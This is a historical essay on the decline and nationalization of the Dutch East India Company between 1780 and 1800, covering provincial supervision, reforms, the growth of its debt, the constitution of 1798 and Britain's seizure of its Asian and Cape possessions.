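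The six formed a new department for Asian affairs, called the Fifth Department. They were to oversee the company's management and report to the States of Holland and their fellow directors. The States General approved the department by the smallest possible majority, and Zeeland at first boycotted it.

Party politics then crippled the department. The Patriots, who opposed William V, Prince of Orange, controlled Holland. William was the stadholder, the Republic's leading hereditary officeholder. He was also director-general of the VOC and normally chose its directors from a short list, but the States General filled these six posts on Holland's recommendation. In 1787 a Prussian army restored William to power. His supporters regarded the department, which had hardly functioned, as a device for taking away his influence. In 1790 Zeeland finally accepted it in a reduced form, as a committee that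 prepared reports for the Gentlemen Seventeen.

By then the directors had asked for money again. In 1788 Holland and Zeeland each appointed a commission to examine the company's finances. Zeeland needed Holland's cooperation to settle its chamber's position with the other chambers, and Holland wanted Zeeland to start paying a proper share. They agreed that Holland would provide three quarters of future support and Zeeland one quarter. This matched the charter's division of the trade, since all the chambers except Zeeland's were in Holland. They also agreed to set up a joint commission to supervise the company.

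The directors held their charter from the States General, not from the two provinces, and might have refused to recognize such a commission. Holland and Zeeland therefore asked the States General to approve it. On 23 March 1790 the deputies of Utrecht objected. They thought it fair to give the two provinces every reassurance about the large sums they had advanced. But they would never agree to turning the company from an institution of the whole Republic into the property of two provinces, answerable only to them. Utrecht was willing to grant Holland and Zeeland only a right to information.

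The majority overruled Utrecht, but the opponents obtained some limits on the commission. Under the resolution of 14 May 1790, the commission would end once the company had repaid Holland and Zeeland. The commission would not affect the sovereignty of the States General over the company, or their right to demand information from the directors at any time.

These limits meant little in practice. A company losing 11 million guilders a year was not going to repay its rescuers, so the commission would last as long as the company did, unless the government itself changed. Utrecht had nevertheless seen that real power over the company was passing to whoever paid its bills, even though the States General had created it and could in theory take back its charter.

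The new commission was stronger than its predecessors. The directors had to consult it on all important matters and show it any document, and each chamber sent it monthly statements of income and spending. Holland dominated it, with four members to Zeeland's two. Before the Zeelanders had attended a meeting, the Hollanders persuaded their province to guarantee the 10 million guilders of July 1790. Zeeland protested but had to guarantee a proportionate loan for its own chamber.

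The commission's members had interests of their own, however. One of the Hollanders was Joachim Rendorp, a burgomaster of Amsterdam, and when he died another Amsterdam burgomaster replaced him. Their city owned the Bank that the company could not repay, and it had the company's largest chamber. This gave them good reasons to make the company efficient, but also strong reasons to keep it alive even if it stayed inefficient.

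### The reforms of 1791–93

In January and July 1791 the Holland members gave their province a long list of proposed changes to the company's administration, its trade and its government in Asia. They took most of these from memoranda by Titsingh, a large shareholder, and by three Amsterdam directors, Falck, Craeyvanger and Scholten.

Many of the proposals were ordinary cost cuts. The reformers calculated the savings from sending only eight ships to Asia in 1791, and looked for cuts in salaries, the company's lodging houses and its gifts of spices. The Gentlemen Seventeen reduced the number of packet boats and wrote to Batavia about new taxes. In April 1791 they took a larger step and left the trade in cloth from Bengal and the Coromandel coast to private merchants. The company no longer had British credit to pay for Bengal cloth.

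The company also needed better prices at its auctions. Until the autumn of 1791, it could offer unsold goods again only at fixed times and in public. It then claimed the right to sell them at any time, and privately if it wished. Willem van Brienen and other merchants complained to the States General on behalf of many tea dealers. A dealer who had just bought tea at auction could now find the company selling the rest of the same cargo to a competitor a week later.

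At the end of 1791 Holland and Zeeland authorized the commission to cut costs and make other useful arrangements at its own discretion, under certain conditions. On 15 March 1792, with the commission's approval, the company's sales committee signed a contract that was to be kept secret from the dealers. It was with the merchants Benjamin Cohen, Abraham Benjamin Cohen and Achard Ephraim, who traded as Cohen and Company. In return for a generous payment, the firm would set minimum prices for the company's goods and buy any unsold goods at those prices.

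If the minimum for a chest of tea was 100 guilders and the best bid was 90, the firm would take the chest at 100. The company would be sure of its 100 guilders, less the firm's fee, and the other bidders would believe the market was stronger than it was. But the firm would still have to sell the tea later, at a loss unless demand recovered, so it would expect a fee large enough to cover that risk. Such a scheme can steady prices through a bad season but cannot raise them for long.

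Benjamin Cohen signed receipts for payments from the Amsterdam chamber between January 1792 and May 1794. The sales committee asked to record them as payments for services that promoted the sales. During the revolution of January 1795, the landlord of the company's lodging house in The Hague hid a sealed chest of the committee's papers in a barrel of hay. The new government's commissioners obtained the chest and kept its contents secret too, because they expected an outcry. The supervisor that the provinces had appointed to protect their money had ended up helping the company mislead its customers.

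The most ambitious reform was to send commissioners-general to Asia with authority to put the company's affairs in order. The company chose Sebastiaan Nederburgh, its chief legal officer, and Simon Frijkenius, a naval commander. They were to work with Governor-General Alting and his deputy, who were responsible for much of what needed reform. Nederburgh had little faith in the company's prospects. In March 1791 he had written a memorandum on how to avoid confusion in what Thomassen's inventory calls the company's "hopeless" condition.

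The commissioners had little time. They were at the Cape in mid-1792 and reached Java only in 1793. Any savings there would have taken another year or so to reach the company's cash in Amsterdam, and by then Holland was cutting its support. They also had to deal with officials who had a lot to lose. Frijkenius started on a salary of 75,000 guilders a year, while the company's resident at Cheribon could reportedly make 130,000 from coffee alone.

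Thomassen blames corrupt and incompetent officials, at home and overseas, for delaying the reforms, and finds that neither the reforms nor the commissioners-general produced the expected results. I. G. Dillo's 1992 study of the company's postwar shipping identifies a more basic problem in disease at Batavia, which killed so many sailors that ships could not find crews for the voyage home. The company could not recruit enough Asian sailors to replace them, partly because it was known for paying and treating them badly. Return fleets left late, with too few ships and too few men, and more ships were wrecked, so cargoes failed to arrive for reasons that better auction rules could not fix.

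There was never a shortage of proposals. In March 1795 the new commissioners wrote to the Amsterdam chamber that the company would have been very rich if writing could have saved it.

### How support shrank

In 1791 the commission asked Holland to guarantee the company's borrowing "once more". Holland agreed, but in December it asked what it should do if the company could not survive without further guarantees. Less than a year later the company needed another 4 million guilders.

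This time investors refused, although both Holland and Zeeland backed the loan. The French advance may explain why. The provinces were arranging the loan in the first half of November 1792. On 6 November a French army defeated the Austrians at Jemappes and then overran Belgium, so investors had reason to wonder what a Dutch province's promise would be worth in a year. Early in 1793 France declared war on Britain and on the stadholder. Holland offered its own chambers 2 million guilders, and later 4 million, to cover the gap, but paid out only half a million. That summer the chambers raised money on bills of exchange guaranteed by Holland to repay what the province had advanced.

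From the end of 1793 Holland was no longer willing to support the whole business. It paid only for what was needed to bring return cargoes to the company's auctions, an arrangement that resembled the anticipations of the years before the war. Zeeland by this time could not pay even what it had already promised. In 1794 Holland allowed another 3.5 million guilders in bills to keep Asian goods coming to the Republic and the trade in Asia going. In December, a month before the French reached Amsterdam, the Gentlemen Seventeen asked the province to release at least 1.5 million more.

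The directors and the province of Holland were now both preparing for the company to fail. Twice in 1793 the directors passed secret resolutions on what to do if the company could not meet its payments at all. On the province's orders, Holland's commissioners considered how to save the trade and the territories if the company fell, because these were the security for its loans. That security had given Holland a reason to keep the company going in 1782, but by 1794 the province was looking for a way to keep the trade and territories without the company.

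Laurens van de Spiegel, Holland's chief minister from December 1787, had been convinced for some time that the only satisfactory solution was for the state to dissolve the company, take over its possessions in full sovereignty and pay off its debts. He did not manage to carry this out before the French invasion.

### Could the company have been saved?

J. J. Steur, who studied the reform proposals in *Herstel of ondergang* (Recovery or ruin, 1984), concluded that the war of 1780–84 was fatal to the company. In his account, the company's position had been improving between 1775 and 1780. Titsingh took a similar view in 1795. He blamed the debts entirely on the war and opposed abolishing the company.

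Thomassen finds this too kind to the directors, who in his view had failed to adapt the company to changes in international trade. Dillo considers the problems with ships and crews serious enough to have endangered even a healthy business. After the war the company paid no dividend in several years, then offered to guarantee the dividend to shareholders who doubled their investment by buying company bonds. Nierstrasz calls this attempt to raise money "too little too late".

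Steur is probably right about the war, but loans could have repaired the damage only if the company could earn enough to pay the interest and repay its debts. In the 1770s its auctions brought in about 1.3 million guilders a year more than it spent in the Netherlands. At the end of the war, interest at 3 per cent on its debt of 38 million would have been 1.1 million a year. If the company had recovered all its old trade and paid no dividend, it could have met the interest and cleared the debt in about seventy years. By 1790 the debt was 91.1 million, and the interest came to 2.7 million a year, about twice the old surplus.

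The company's old trade did not recover. In 1784 Britain abolished almost all its import duty on tea, which ruined the smugglers who had been buying tea in the Republic and selling it in Britain. The company had also lost its most important post on the Coromandel coast, and had to buy or charter private ships to replace its own. Its sales never again covered the cost of its fleets.

A rescue was therefore just about possible in 1783, but only with a much smaller company and patient creditors. The state would probably also have had to take over some of the cost of garrisons and forts. By 1790, more loans could only postpone the company's end. Somebody had to accept the loss on the old loans, and Van de Spiegel's was the only plan on offer that addressed this.

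### A soft budget constraint?

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" around 1980 to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies wasted so much. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs from its own income and from loans it can be expected to repay. The constraint is soft if the firm expects others, usually the state, to cover its losses. A single unforeseen rescue does not necessarily change how managers behave, but managers who expect another spend more freely because they have less reason to cut costs.

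Holland kept rescuing the company because it kept finding that another loan was cheaper than a collapse. It gave a guarantee "once more" in 1791, and the company came back for help in 1792. The guarantees also removed a check on the company, because investors who trusted the province had little reason to ask how the directors were running the business.

It is harder to show that the directors spent more because they expected to be rescued, though their behaviour after the war does look complacent. Steur found that the Gentlemen Seventeen produced no recovery plan of their own until 1788, and then only in reply to a letter from the stadholder. One director, Cornelis van der Oudermeulen, had offered them detailed proposals in 1772 and 1785. According to Dillo, the directors mostly believed their troubles were temporary. They preferred to build their own ships even though private ones were better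 and cheaper, and worried constantly about jobs in the company's yards.

But the company had behaved much the same way before 1780, when the provinces were not yet covering its losses and it still paid dividends it had not earned. Its private lenders were so patient in those years that they may have softened the constraint themselves. Much of the spending after the war was also hard to avoid, because the company needed new ships and could not dismiss its garrisons without risking the territories. In some years it did stop the dividend, which it had never done in the decades before the war.

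The timing of the company's cuts is better evidence for Kornai's idea. The company gave up the Indian cloth trade in April 1791, when further support was no longer certain, three months after the Holland members' report. But the commission was also pressing for cuts, so the directors may have been following its advice rather than reacting to the risk of losing state support. Holland did harden the budget constraint after 1793, but the war with France disrupted everything else at the same time.

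The chambers' budgets would make a better test. From 1790 the chambers regularly sent the commission estimates of their income and spending for the months ahead. The commission's papers compare some of these estimates with the actual results. If the chambers overspent most in the months after a new guarantee, and least when support was in doubt, the expectation of rescue was probably making the losses worse. If they overspent by about the same amount throughout, the company's costs were too high for its remaining trade.

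## The state takes over, 1795–1800

In January 1795 a French army crossed the frozen rivers into Holland, and Dutch revolutionaries took over the government. Within days the VOC's directors lost the people who had put them in office. William V, the stadholder, fled to England on 18 January, and the burgomasters, several of whom were directors themselves, lost control of Amsterdam. Since 1748 the stadholder had chosen new directors from short lists, as Gaastra explains, and William had also kept a personal representative in the company, first the banker Thomas Hope and from 1770 Hope's son John. Many of the new rulers were Patriots, the stadholder's old opponents, with little reason to protect the directors.

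The country became the Batavian Republic, an ally of France, but at first it kept its old structure. The Provisional Representatives of the People of Holland replaced the States of Holland. The States General continued to meet, with new members, and each province kept its own treasury and debts. The company therefore still held its charter from the States General and got most of its money from the province of Holland.

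On 30 January the Provisional Representatives dismissed Holland's four members of the commission that supervised the company and appointed Brouerius van der Velden, Johan du Tour, Guillelmus Titsingh and Christiaan Beresteyn in their place. Thomassen found that in 1790 the old commission had dropped a clerk named Hoefhamer, before he could start work, because of his Patriot sympathies. The new members dismissed the man who had got the job and gave it to Hoefhamer.

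The directors stayed in office for another thirteen months. Holland could replace its own commissioners immediately, but the directors held office under the charter, which only the States General could change.

### From Titsingh's report to the decree

Titsingh, the major shareholder whose ideas had shaped the reforms of 1791, dominated the new commission. Du Tour called him "the rudder of the ship". Titsingh considered the directors useless and wanted to abolish the chambers and put the whole business under one board. But he blamed the debts on the war with Britain, so he thought the company could and should survive. He also stood to lose his own money if it failed.

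The commission reported along these lines on 15 June 1795. The Provisional Representatives had already decided to abolish the company and wanted advice only on how to do it. They rejected the report the same day, added six members to the commission and told it to draft a plan for removing the directors at once. The new members outvoted the old ones, and three of the original members opposed the resulting plan.

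On 15 September the Provisional Representatives adopted a decree to abolish the company's existing management, according to its title in Dutch Pamphlets Online, *Decreet tot vernietiging van het tegenwoordige bewind der Oost-Indische Compagnie*. Two days later Holland's deputies took the plan to the States General. A national committee, with most of its members from Holland, would replace the directors and the chambers, but the charter would stay in force. Holland announced it would give the company no more money until the other provinces agreed.

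That condition made the plan hard to refuse. In 1790 Utrecht could object to Holland's control of the company without risk, because Holland would pay anyway. In 1795 a province that wanted to keep the directors would have needed someone else to pay for them. Zeeland, the only other province with a large stake, could no longer pay its part of the support. Its chamber's debts to the other chambers kept growing, and in 1796 those chambers considered asking the States General to intervene. Holland was neither willing nor able to lend Zeeland its share.

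The other provinces raised many objections, and the States General dealt with the plan on four days in November and early December. The majority adopted it on 24 December 1795, fourteen weeks after Holland proposed it.

Keeping the charter was a sensible precaution because it was the legal basis for the company's monopoly and for its officials' authority in Asia. If the States General had cancelled it during a war, any Dutch merchant could have claimed the right to trade in Asia, and creditors would have asked who now owed them their money. The charter was in any case due to expire at the end of 1796. The States General had raised the question of renewal in October 1793, and the directors had asked their commissioners-general in Batavia for advice. The commissioners-general signed their report on 4 July 1795, nineteen days after Holland had ordered a plan for removing the directors.

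### The East Indies Committee

The new Committee for the Affairs of the East Indian Trade and Possessions, or East Indies Committee, took its oath on 16 February 1796 and replaced the directors when it began work on 1 March. On the same day, the first elected National Assembly replaced the States General, which had granted the company's charter. The committee was entirely subordinate to the Assembly.

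Colenbrander's *Inventaris van de archieven van het Comité* gives the committee 28 members, with 17 from Holland, 6 from Zeeland and 5 from the other provinces. Nine dealt with trade and shipping, seven with defence, seven with the government of the Asian posts and the Cape, and five with finance. Other accounts give 21. The breakdowns by province and by department both add up to 28, so that is probably the number in the decree, and some seats may have stayed empty.

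Holland's share of the seats had fallen to 61 per cent. Its chambers had held twelve or thirteen of the Gentlemen Seventeen's seats, or more than 70 per cent. The provinces without a chamber had gained five places. Holland gave up some influence to get rid of the chambers, but it kept a majority.

The committee had no money to fit out ships, so for the time being it sent none to Asia. It gave up the idea of running its own fleet and arranged for a Danish firm to carry goods under a neutral flag. It also sent delegates to deal with the return ships lying in ports in Norway and Portugal. By 1797 it had moved the work to Amsterdam and dismissed many employees, to the dismay of the other five chamber cities.

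It also began to close the company's books. A new commercial office handled the accounts of the colonial trade and the liquidation of the old company, according to Colenbrander's *Inventaris van de archieven betreffende de Comptabiliteit van de Oost-Indische Bezittingen, 1795-1813* (1901). Instructions of 13 July 1797 required the chief bookkeeper to keep a "liquidation ledger". The bookkeepers in Zeeland received these instructions in October. Two months later they replied that the instructions seemed to suit Amsterdam, but that their own work was completely different.

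The committee also had trouble getting records from Titsingh. In March 1796 it asked him for the papers of the earlier supervisory commissions, and he answered that they were not his to give away. The committee gave up after several more requests. He and his former colleagues handed the papers over in 1801, after the government formally authorized it.

The state took over the company's management under the decree of 1795, but the property, debts and shares still belonged, at least in name, to a chartered company.

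### The articles of 1798

The constitution of 1798 settled who owned the company. Radicals who wanted a single national state had seized power that January. Their assembly adopted the constitution on 17 March, the date at the end of the version in DBNL, a digital library of Dutch literature. Citizens voted on it on 23 April, according to *Democratie in kinderschoenen* (de Jong, 2018), a study of the country's first two referendums. Three articles in the DBNL text deal directly with the company.

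Article 247 transferred all the possessions and property of the "former" East India Company to the Batavian Republic, together with all the company's debts, and annulled its charters. If the Republic had taken only the property, the creditors would have been left with claims on an empty company. Holland, which held a pledge on the company's goods as security for its loans and guarantees, would in that case have had a claim against the national government.

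Article 248 required the nation to compensate the shareholders by buying them out, but it specified no price, date or source of money. By contrast, article 202 required the government to start exchanging provincial bonds for national ones within three months of the new legislature's first sitting, and to finish within three years of the constitution's adoption.

Article 249 kept most of the trade with Asia, including the import of tea from China, in state hands "for the time being". Until the legislature approved a new charter, the state was to run this trade under the last charter granted to the East Indies Committee. The radicals were evidently willing to accept a monopoly. But the legislature could change this article by ordinary legislation, whereas the rest of the constitution was protected from amendment until the end of 1803.

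Other articles put the Asian possessions under a council of nine, responsible to the national executive. Its members would each receive 4,000 guilders a year and could not engage in trade, own land in the colonies or hold any other office. The company's directors had been merchants, bankers and burgomasters, and some of them had lent it money. The company had relied on its own income and credit for almost two centuries, but now the executive would ask the legislature each year to vote whatever money the possessions needed. The executive would also publish the accounts and pay any surplus into the treasury.

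### Why the company has four closing dates

Histories of the company put its end in 1796, 1798, 1799 or 1800, because its powers, property and charter came to an end separately.

| Date | What ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1796 | The authority of the directors and chambers | The charter, the shares and the debts |
| Spring 1798 | The company's ownership of its property, and its own charters | The trade monopoly, run by the East Indies Committee |
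| 31 December 1799 | The last charter | The committee |
| 15 May 1800 | The committee | The state monopoly, under the new council |

The company's end is usually dated to 31 December 1799. Vink writes in *The East Indies* that the charter lapsed on that day, while the Nationaal Archief dates its revocation to 1 January 1800. Neither account fits easily with article 247, which had annulled the company's charters more than a year and a half earlier.

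Article 249 probably explains the discrepancy. The charter due to expire at the end of 1796 had been extended to the end of 1798. By then the East Indies Committee was running the company, and the constitution describes the last charter as granted to the committee. On this reading, the government cancelled the old company's rights in 1798 but kept the committee's charter in force and later extended it to the end of 1799. The text of that extension would show whether this is correct.

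The company ended for its directors in 1796, and its bookkeepers were liquidating it by 1797. The constitution of 1798 was the decisive legal step because it transferred the company's property and debts to the state. The company's charter expired at the end of 1799, but almost nothing else happened then, and the war prevented any real change in the trade.

### What the company owed

The last reliable figure for the company's debt in the Netherlands is 91.1 million guilders, at the end of the financial year 1789–90. The company's cash totals, which *The East Indies* takes from De Korte's study of the accounts, show roughly how the debt grew after that.

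| Period | Spending (million guilders) | Auction sales (million guilders) | Shortfall (million guilders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–90 | 212.3 | 145.9 | 66.4 |
| 1790–95 | 86.7 | 61.2 | 25.5 |

If the company borrowed the whole shortfall of 1790–95, it owed about 117 million guilders by 1795. For the previous decade, the same method adds a shortfall of 66.4 million to the 26 million owed when the war broke out. The total is 92.4 million, close to the recorded 91.1 million, which suggests that the higher of the two debt figures for 1780 is the better one.

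The company was shrinking in its last years. Its average yearly shortfall fell from 6.6 million guilders in the 1780s to 5.1 million in 1790–95, but its auction sales also fell, from 14.6 million a year to 12.2 million. In both periods, sales covered only about 70 per cent of spending.

Gaastra puts the debt at well over 100 million guilders when the state took over in March 1796, which agrees with the estimate. Reynders, however, writes in a popular account that the company left a debt of 219 million. At 3 per cent, unpaid interest would have raised 117 million to about 133 million by the end of 1799. To reach 219 million, the East Indies Committee would have had to borrow another 86 million in less than five years. That is about 19 million a year, more than the company had spent on its entire business in the Netherlands in the early 1790s, even though the committee was sending out hardly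 any ships. The figure may include other colonial costs, or it may be a slip for 119 million, which would fit the estimate for 1795.

The state's bookkeepers drew up a balance on 31 December 1800, with summaries of the old company's ledgers. The balance survives in the national archives and is the most likely place to find a reliable final total.

### Who bore the loss

The republic's promise to take over all the company's debts was less generous than it sounds, because taxpayers in Holland and Zeeland would have had to pay most of them even if the company had collapsed. Holland had provided or guaranteed about three quarters of the company's borrowing after 1780. If the debt grew by 91 million guilders between 1780 and 1795, Holland was already responsible for roughly 68 million of the increase. Zeeland had guaranteed part of the rest, and most of the debt from before the war had also become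 guaranteed bonds.

The constitution's main effect was to share that burden with the rest of the country. Article 201 made the provinces' old debts and commitments those of the whole nation. Taxpayers in Utrecht, which had wanted the company to remain a national institution, now had to help pay for it.

The bondholders exchanged a claim on a failed company for a claim on the state. Article 203 protected provincial bonds from any cut in principal or interest, and it probably protected guaranteed company bonds too, since the guarantee was a provincial commitment. It is less clear whether it covered bonds without a guarantee, which the republic took over only under article 247. But Napoleon annexed the country in 1810 and cut the interest on its public debt to a third. If a 1,000-guilder bond at 3 per cent had become part of that debt, it would then have paid 10 guilders a year instead of 30.

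Historians disagree about what happened to the Bank of Amsterdam's claim. According to Gaastra, the city took over a debt of 5.1 million guilders from the Bank to limit the damage. Quinn and Roberds found 7.7 million in the Bank's ledgers at the end of 1782, and the debt still on the books ten years later. The Bank had lent another 2.5 million in 1782, which explains the difference in amounts. The ledgers are better evidence of who held the claim. But the city owned the Bank, so a transfer between them would not have reduced Amsterdam's overall loss.

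Many of the company's employees in the Netherlands lost their jobs by 1797. Employees' claims continued for a generation after the company ended, as the surviving papers on their pay and pensions run to 1825. Colenbrander lists 871 petitions to the East Indies Committee between March 1796 and May 1800, with an index of the petitioners' names. Researchers could use those papers to find out how many former employees asked for help and what they received.

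The shareholders did worst. Gaastra finds that their shares became worthless after 1796. The compensation promised in article 248 would have cost 6.4 million guilders at face value, a small sum beside the debt. Investors probably had little faith in this promise, since the shares should otherwise have kept some value. The government may have paid something later, but there is no good evidence that it did.

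The constitution's offer to the shareholders is surprising, because shareholders in an insolvent firm normally receive nothing until it has paid every creditor, and the Company owed far more than it could pay. Its drafters may have worried about seizing private property, since the constitution's first article makes protecting people's goods a purpose of society.

### Was it a bankruptcy?

The company was bankrupt in the ordinary sense of the word. It stopped paying its lenders in 1781, and by 1790 it was insolvent. *The Activities of S.C. Nederburgh* puts its capital in Asia that year at 23.5 million guilders. Even if the company still had all 28 million guilders of ships and stocks it had owned in the Netherlands in 1780, its assets would have been 51.5 million, about 40 million less than its debts in the Netherlands.

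The VOC never went through a legal bankruptcy. When an Amsterdam merchant failed, a city court called the Chamber of Insolvent Estates took charge of his property, sold it and divided the proceeds among his creditors, unless they agreed to accept part of what he owed them. The VOC came closest to this with the wartime moratorium, which Holland granted to prevent a bankruptcy.

A court could have auctioned the ships, tea and warehouses, but it would have struggled to sell the government of Java or a garrison of unpaid soldiers. Holland's pledge gave it first claim on the proceeds, so creditors without a guarantee might have received very little. The state was the only realistic buyer for the territories, and it was already the largest creditor.

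The end of the VOC is better described as a nationalization than as a bankruptcy. The state took over the company's management in 1796 and its property and debts in 1798. The creditors kept their claims in full, though only against the state, whereas in a normal bankruptcy they would have received the assets and accepted a loss on their claims.

### Debt without a revolution

Even without the French invasion, the company would probably have ended in much the same way, though more slowly. Van de Spiegel, Holland's chief minister under the old regime, already wanted the state to take the company over, and the old commission was working out how to put the management in fewer hands before the company failed. The charter's expiry at the end of 1796 would have given Holland an obvious opportunity to act.

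The main reason for doubt is that the old Republic was slow to reform anything. Its first supervisory commission took four years to add six directors to the Amsterdam chamber. The stadholder would have lost his power to choose the directors, and the burgomasters their seats on the board. Zeeland would have defended its chamber, and Utrecht would have opposed any plan that gave the company to Holland. The States General could have avoided these quarrels by extending the charter a few years at a time, as it had done before with less troubled companies.

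But every extension would have needed somebody to cover a shortfall of about 5 million guilders a year, and investors had already refused one guaranteed loan in 1792. If they refused because the French advance frightened them, they might have kept lending for some years in a more peaceful Europe, which would have delayed the takeover. The old directors would then probably have stayed on as managers, and Holland and Zeeland would have kept most of the debt. It took the revolution to remove the directors and chambers completely and to create a national treasury that could take over provincial debts.

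### A revolution without debt

A company with healthy finances would have had a better chance of surviving the revolution. The new rulers would certainly have replaced some of the directors, because the stadholder had chosen them. But they left the old board in office for over a year, until Holland forced the change by refusing to pay. Holland could not have used that threat against a company that funded itself through its auctions, and Titsingh's plan for a single reformed board might well have been adopted.

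The new government also seems to have been fairly respectful of investors. It offered compensation for shares in a hopelessly insolvent company, so it would have struggled to offer less for valuable ones. At 1777 share prices, buying out the shareholders would have cost about 24 million guilders. The republic could not spare that much, since France had made it promise 100 million in the peace treaty of May 1795.

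The same treaty is also the best argument on the other side. A government that owed France 100 million guilders might have been tempted to demand loans from a rich company until its wealth was gone. The VOC had occasionally paid the old States General for a new charter, and its current charter was about to expire.

The Bank of Amsterdam is a partial comparison. The same group of families had run it, and by some estimates it was also insolvent, yet the revolutionaries did not abolish it, and it stayed open until 1820. The Bank did not need a new loan every year because its account holders could not demand coin. The company did need yearly loans, and each one gave Holland a chance to set conditions. The directors probably lost their independence more because of the yearly shortage of cash than because of the size of the debt.

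War would also have endangered a debt-free company. The revolution made the Dutch allies of France and so brought them into another war with Britain. The previous one had cost the company most of its net capital. Even if the VOC had entered 1795 in its pre-1780 condition, the new war would again have cut it off from Asia, and it would probably have asked the government for money within a few years.

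## What became of the territories, army and officials

In the late eighteenth century the VOC ruled between 2.4 and 2.9 million people, more than lived in the Dutch Republic. The state's takeover of the company in 1796–98 had little effect on who governed them. British troops ended VOC rule at the Cape and on the coast of Ceylon before the East Indies Committee had started work. On Java the company's government continued for another twelve years, with many of the same men and most of the same rules.

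### The Kew Letters

William V, the exiled stadholder, was staying at Kew, outside London, when British politicians persuaded him to write to the governors of the Dutch colonies. In the Kew Letters of February 1795, he told them to admit British ships and troops so that the French could not seize the posts first. A 1788 treaty gave him some grounds for this. It allowed the British and the Dutch to send forces into each other's overseas territories against a common European enemy, though its negotiators had not foreseen that the Dutch government would change sides.

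Because of the letters, VOC officials had to decide whose orders to follow. The directors in the Netherlands still held office, but under a government allied with France, and William, the company's director-general, had fled the country.

In June 1795 a British squadron sailed into False Bay, and two officers brought the governing council at the Cape a copy of the prince's letter. *Verdediging van die Kaap in 1795* (Potgieter, 2001) follows the council's debate through its minutes. Colonel Robert Gordon, who commanded the garrison, wanted to welcome the British as allies if the administration stayed unchanged and British troops took orders from Commissioner-General Sluysken. Other members replied that a fugitive prince had signed the letter in a foreign country, and that they owed their loyalty to the Netherlands and not to a party. The council thanked the British for their interest and said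 it could defend the Cape itself.

On 19 June Major-General Craig came to Cape Town with a fuller offer. Britain would keep the colony's laws and customs, leave officials in their posts until London decided otherwise, and pay the VOC's soldiers if they swore allegiance to the British Crown. The council refused again. Craig landed about 800 men at Simon's Town on 14 July, according to his dispatch in The London Gazette, the British government's official newspaper. On 7 August he marched on the pass at Muizenberg with about 1,600. The Cape surrendered in mid-September.

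According to *Abraham Josias Sluysken, Commissioner-General, from 2nd September 1793 to 16th September 1795* (2011), a chapter of a reissued older history, the VOC could not afford a garrison capable of defending the colony. The same chapter puts the company's debt at ten million pounds. At about 11 guilders to the pound, that is roughly 110 million guilders, close to the estimate of 117 million for 1795. In February 1794 the company had declared itself unable to pay the interest.

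In 1792 a hired regiment from Württemberg left the Cape for Batavia because the VOC was short of money. Afterwards the Cape had about 1,270 regular soldiers, by Potgieter's figures. A Dutch frigate captain thought 2,500 would make it hard to take from the sea. The defenders were also divided. Most soldiers and settlers favoured the Patriots, while most officers favoured the prince. Some settlers wanted the States General to govern the Cape directly, others wanted independence, and settlers at Swellendam had declared a republic. Even if the company had had the money for more soldiers, the settlers would still have been unwilling to fight for it.

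The terms of Malacca's surrender, printed in The London Gazette, describe shots between a British warship and a Dutch armed vessel, and fire from a Dutch battery on British troops coming ashore. Malacca is nevertheless often listed among the posts that obeyed the prince without a fight. After the surrender, the British confirmed the Dutch government's full authority in civil matters. A British officer took command of the fort and joined the council as its second member. Governor Couperus promised monthly payments for the British troops as far as Malacca's resources allowed, and he agreed to ask the VOC's government in Batavia to cover their cost.

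The letters gave some governors an excuse to surrender and made others unsure of themselves, but the colonies fell mainly because of British force. The Cape's council rejected the prince's authority and lost the colony anyway. Java, which no British expedition attacked in those years, stayed Dutch.

### What Britain took and what it gave back

By the spring of 1796 Britain held more than half of the VOC's territory. The constitution of 1798 therefore transferred to the Batavian Republic many places the company no longer controlled.

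| Possession | When Britain took it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Malacca | August 1795 | Returned in 1818, ceded to Britain in 1824 |
| The Cape | September 1795 | Returned in 1803, retaken in 1806 and kept |
| Cochin and the Malabar coast | October 1795 | Kept |
| Posts in Bengal, at Surat and on the Coromandel coast | 1795 | Returned after the Napoleonic Wars, ceded in 1824 |
| West Sumatra | 1795 | Returned in 1819 |
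| Coast of Ceylon | August 1795 to February 1796 | Kept |
| Ambon and Banda | February and March 1796 | Returned in 1803, retaken in 1810, returned in 1817 |
| Java | August and September 1811 | Returned in 1816 |

The 1802 Treaty of Amiens was supposed to reverse most of these conquests. Article III, as given in Napoleon & Empire's *Treaty of Amiens*, required Britain to return every Dutch possession except those on Ceylon. War broke out again the next year, before the British had handed Malacca over. The Anglo-Dutch treaty of August 1814 returned most of the Asian possessions but left the Cape with Britain.

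When Colombo surrendered on 15 February 1796, the negotiators had to deal with the company's local debts as well as its warehouses. The VOC had borrowed from its employees and from the inhabitants of Ceylon. When short of cash, it had also issued promissory notes for about 500,000 rix-dollars, at least half of which were still in its treasury. Governor Van Angelbeek warned the British that the colony would be ruined if they did not honour the notes.

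Under the terms published in The London Gazette, the British agreed to exchange up to £50,000 of the notes for certificates paying 3 per cent a year, as long as they held that part of the coast. If the Dutch regained Ceylon, they would also take back the debt.

The British were not being generous. Van Angelbeek valued the company's cinnamon, pepper, cloth and other goods at about 2.5 million rupees, against no more than 600,000 for all its local debts, unpaid wages and notes. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but even at half his figure the goods would have been worth twice the debts. The VOC's government on Ceylon was probably solvent, although the company as a whole was hopelessly insolvent. Holland could not enforce its pledge on the company's goods against an occupying army.

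Other articles in The London Gazette set out different terms for different groups of the company's soldiers and employees. European soldiers went to Madras as prisoners of war. So did the Malay soldiers, with their wives and children, and any who did not join the British army were to go to Java at Britain's expense. Indian soldiers could go home. Local employees kept their jobs subject to good behaviour, and the Dutch court had twelve months to finish its civil cases under Dutch law. European officials could stay as private individuals, but the British commanders left the question of the officials' unpaid wages to the king. The commanders also took over the company's political prisoners, Asian princes and nobles confined on Ceylon, and agreed to keep paying their allowances.

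The VOC had already lost one of its Ceylon regiments in 1795, when the Swiss count who owned it moved it to British service. In Colombo the entire council and all but one of the staff officers favoured surrender. According to Lakdiva, a Sri Lankan history website, they did so because surrender would protect private property and public servants' pensions. The VOC had no credit and could hardly offer the same protection.

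### Why Java stayed Dutch until 1811

Britain did not invade Java, the VOC's most valuable remaining possession, until 1811. In 1795 the British mainly wanted to protect their route to India. Francis Baring, chairman of the English East India Company, had argued for taking the Cape because whoever held it could protect or harass British ships, though he expected little profit from it as a colony. Java was not on the route to India. It also had a larger garrison than the Cape, and Batavia's diseases would have killed many of the occupying troops.

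In 1801 the British Governor-General in India listed Batavia as a possible next target for a force bound for the Red Sea, but no invasion followed. A naval blockade kept most Dutch ships away from Java at much lower cost.

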